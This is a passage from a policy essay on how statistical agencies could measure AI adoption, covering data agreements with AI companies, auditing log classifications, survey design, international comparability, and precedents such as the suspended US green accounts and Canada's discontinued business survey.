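None of these surveys would give agencies the detail in usage logs. The Foundation proposes voluntary agreements, with the Labor Department's Workforce AI Research Hub helping to set common standards for anonymised data. Eurostat reached a similar agreement in 2020, when Airbnb, Booking.com, Expedia and Tripadvisor agreed to give it figures on short-term rentals, which ordinary hotel statistics largely missed. Voluntary agreements are quick to set up, but a company can withdraw when the figures become embarrassing.

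An agency could also buy the data. A contract can fix definitions and delivery dates for several years, but when it ends the company can raise the price, and a statistical series is hard to abandon once people depend on it.

The remaining option is a legal duty to report. The law requires Canadian universities, for example, to complete Statistics Canada's *Tuition and Living Accommodation Costs (TLAC), Academic year 2026/2027*, and generally forbids the agency from releasing anything that would identify a respondent. But legal powers don't guarantee public consent. In 2018 Statistics Canada planned to obtain the bank transactions of about 500,000 people from nine banks, and it shelved the plan after a public outcry. Collecting chatbot conversations could provoke similar objections, since they can be more private than bank transactions.

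It would be better for the companies to do the counting and send the agency only tables. The agency would publish the definitions, including what counts as one use and how to separate work from personal use. Each company would classify a random sample of its logs on its own computers, remove small groups and report the totals. The law should let the agency use the tables only for statistics, so that a regulator could not use them as evidence against the company.

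The agency would still need to audit the classification, because small error rates can badly distort the figures for uncommon tasks. Suppose 2% of conversations are about bookkeeping, and a company's software correctly labels 90% of these but also mislabels 5% of all other conversations as bookkeeping. The company would then report a bookkeeping share of 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true share. An auditor could measure both error rates by running the software on test conversations whose subject is already known, and then correct the reported share as (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%. Using the same test conversations at every company would also show whether the companies were applying the definitions in the same way.

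Statisticians cannot calculate a national adoption rate by adding up companies' user counts, even from audited logs, because only a survey of people can measure how many use more than one company's AI. If one company has 60 million users and another has 50 million, together they might have anywhere from 60 million to 110 million, depending on how many people use both.

### A possible design

A workable system could combine these proposals with a few safeguards that they lack:

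| Part | What it would measure | Cost to respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Core questions in the CPS and BTOS | AI adoption by workers and by businesses | Perhaps a minute a month for a worker; part of a nine-minute form for a business |
| A module that changes with the technology | Capability use and task substitution | About 20 questions once a year for workers who use AI |
| An overlap whenever the wording changes | The effect of the new wording | No extra time |
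| Wage records with occupation and hours, linked to the BTOS | Jobs and hours in each occupation, at firms with and without AI | More entries in employers' quarterly reports |
| Audited tables from AI companies | The tasks people bring to AI | Staff time at a few companies; none for users |
| An international manual | No new data, but comparable national figures | None directly |

The core question should describe what a person does rather than name a technology. A first draft might ask whether someone had, in the past week, used a computer program that writes, answers questions or carries out tasks when given instructions in everyday language. This leaves out older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts a bakery's sales, which would need their own question. But like the definition of an online sale, it could still apply when devices or products change.

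The module would cover newer kinds of AI, and statisticians would expect to rewrite it often. The Foundation's supplement already has a category for systems that carry out computer projects in several steps on their own. It also has a question about how much time people spend using AI on the days they use it. That question will become less useful, because a worker who gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it running all afternoon may spend two minutes on it and get more done than someone who chats with an AI for an hour. A better question might be who or what did most of the work on a particular task last month.

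The Foundation expects its wording to need updating but does not plan for an overlap. In the BTOS, an overlap would mean splitting each panel at random between the old and new wordings for a full 12-week cycle. Businesses would do no extra work. The Census Bureau would lose some precision, as the margin of error on an adoption rate of 25% would widen from about 0.6 percentage points with 20,000 answers to 0.85 with 10,000. But the overlap would let it publish a separate adjustment for each large industry, which would be useful because a change of wording can affect industries very differently.

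Linking business and worker records would make better use of answers people have already given. Statistics Canada tells farmers in its *2025 Biannual Potato Area and Yield Survey* that it may combine their answers with administrative records to save them work. The Census Bureau could do the same with the BTOS and wage records. It might find, for instance, that over two years the number of bookkeepers fell by 10% at firms that had started using AI and by 3% at similar firms that hadn't. As the Foundation warns, AI might still not be the cause, because firms often adopt it while expanding or reorganising. The low response rate of the BTOS would also limit how many firms could be linked.

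Statistical agencies need a manual because figures from different countries can look comparable when they aren't. In spring 2026 the AI adoption rate was 19.5% among American businesses and 19.2% among Canadian ones, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The American question covered use in any business function over two weeks, while the Canadian one covered use in producing goods or delivering services over 12 months. The narrower kind of use lowers the Canadian figure and the longer period raises it, so the near match is probably a coincidence.

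Writing a manual this early risks preserving a bad definition. There is some precedent for this, since the Frascati rules for counting research still favour large laboratories and housework is still outside GDP. But waiting also loses information, because statisticians cannot go back to 2023 and ask businesses a better question. A manual could reduce that risk by fixing only the core question, the period it covers and the types of business to include, and leaving the rest to the module. It should also require countries to keep detailed answers, so that statisticians can regroup them if the definition changes.

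### What has changed since the 1940s

The British Treasury urgently needed national accounts to set its wartime taxes. Central banks and legislators want AI statistics today, but hardly any of their decisions require them, so the work of producing them is easier to postpone.

The makers of the national accounts also had a forum for debate, the Conference on Research in Income and Wealth, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) set up in 1936 and which still meets. The NBER now also has a project on measuring AI, led by the economists Karen Dynan and Erik Brynjolfsson, who organised a conference at Stanford in May 2026. The call for papers, *AI and Economic Measurement*, included topics that statistical agencies need help with, such as adjusting prices for quality and valuing AI models. It also included ways of using AI to produce statistics, such as having language models stand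 in for survey respondents.

This project could become the forum that AI statistics need if the officials who compile the figures take part, as they did in 1936, and the group tries to agree on a core question. A research conference alone probably won't achieve that. Schmidt Sciences, which supports the project, was founded by the former head of Google and his wife, so a forum that set definitions for the AI industry would need other funders. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation also helped fund the May conference, and its authors had to disclose their financial ties.

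The UN's 2025 rules set a common standard for including AI in the national accounts, but surveys of AI use have no equivalent of the Frascati Manual. The lack of one need not be discouraging, because Britain and the United States both had working national accounts before the UN published a common system.

Agencies' capacity is a bigger concern. The Commerce Department had a permanent staff working on national income from 1934. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) counts ten announcements by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in 2024 and 2025 that it was cutting back its statistics.

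AI products change faster than the goods that the first national accountants measured. A loaf of bread was much the same in 1947 as in 1934, so the accountants could spend 13 years improving their tables. When BLS tested its new unemployment questions in the 1990s, it ran the old and new questions side by side, and the main overlap lasted 18 months. An AI question that took that long to test might describe products that people had stopped using. A 12-week overlap would be less thorough, but it would finish before the question went out of date.

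The concentration of data in a few companies has a precedent. Much of what Kuznets knew about railways came from reports that the companies had to file with their regulator. Collecting a standard report from a handful of AI companies should be easier than surveying 1.2 million businesses. But AI companies' logs contain their customers' private messages, whereas the railways reported on their own wages and freight.

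### The green accounts that Congress stopped

New accounts can fail even when the work is good. In 1992 BEA began a set of environmental accounts, separate from GDP, to show how the economy used natural resources. According to the National Academies, the Ford, Carter, Bush and Clinton administrations supported the idea. The National Research Council's *Nature's Numbers* (1999) describes the plan's three phases. BEA would start with oil, gas and minerals, move on to timber, fish and water, and finish with things that have no market price, such as clean air.

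It published the first results in April 1994. Within months, a congressional committee told the Commerce Department to suspend the work until an independent body had examined the methods and how the government would use the figures. Resources' *Greening the GDP* notes that the reasons for the suspension were never entirely clear. President Clinton had promoted the project as "Green GDP" in an Earth Day speech, and some members of Congress may have expected new regulations to follow.

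The independent panel's report, five years later, praised the first accounts as sound and objective, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Accounting for Renewable and Environmental Resources* (2000). But the United States did not renew its effort until 2023, according to Muller, Fenichel and Bohman in *Measuring and Accounting for Environmental Public Goods*. The pilot accounts described in the White House's *A Successful Inaugural Year for Natural Capital Accounting in the United States* (2024) came 30 years after the bureau's first ones. In the meantime, the European Union passed a law in 2011 requiring its members to compile environmental accounts, and Britain started its own in 2014.

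The American accounts were stopped even though their methods were good and BEA had started with the easiest part. BEA had published its whole plan, so anyone who objected to putting a price on clean air later had a reason to stop the work while it covered only oil and gas. The project was also closely associated with one president, whereas the 1934 report responded to a Senate request. AI statistics are better placed in this respect, because senators from both parties have asked for them. Kelly's ten-year requirement would also help, though a later Congress could repeal it or withhold funding.

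### Canada ends its survey

Canada no longer runs the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, a quarterly survey that began during the pandemic and measured AI use well. In the second quarter of 2024, 6.1% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2024). The figure was 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in 2026. All three figures cover the same kind of use over the same length of time, so the tripling is easier to interpret than the rise in the American rate.

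The last edition of Statistics Canada's business survey came out in late summer 2026. Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, reported that the share of businesses planning to use AI had more than doubled since 2024, while 52.7% had no plans to. The agency said it dropped the survey because of federal budget cuts, to reduce duplication and focus its resources (Gruske, *StatCan releases final survey on Canadian businesses*). Global News reported that the agency was cutting about 850 jobs. Nothing suggests that the government disliked the results.

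Statistics Canada will discontinue some surveys where it can get the data in other ways, and make more use of administrative records, according to its *Delivering trusted data through change*. That may work for many subjects, but tax and payroll records don't show which businesses use AI. In Imagine Canada's *Cancellation of the Canadian Survey of Business Conditions* (2026), a group of charities and researchers asked the government to run the survey twice a year instead of cancelling it. They estimated that this would still have saved about a million Canadian dollars a year. It could also have preserved the AI series, since all three of its figures came from second-quarter surveys.

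Relying on private data alone might save a government money, but payment companies and AI companies have data only on their own customers, so they need an independent national figure to adjust their data to. An official survey could provide one, even if it ran only twice a year. Private data are still useful because they are often faster and more detailed. Even the Foundation, which wants more official surveys, would combine wage records with Anthropic's figures to study AI's effect on occupations.
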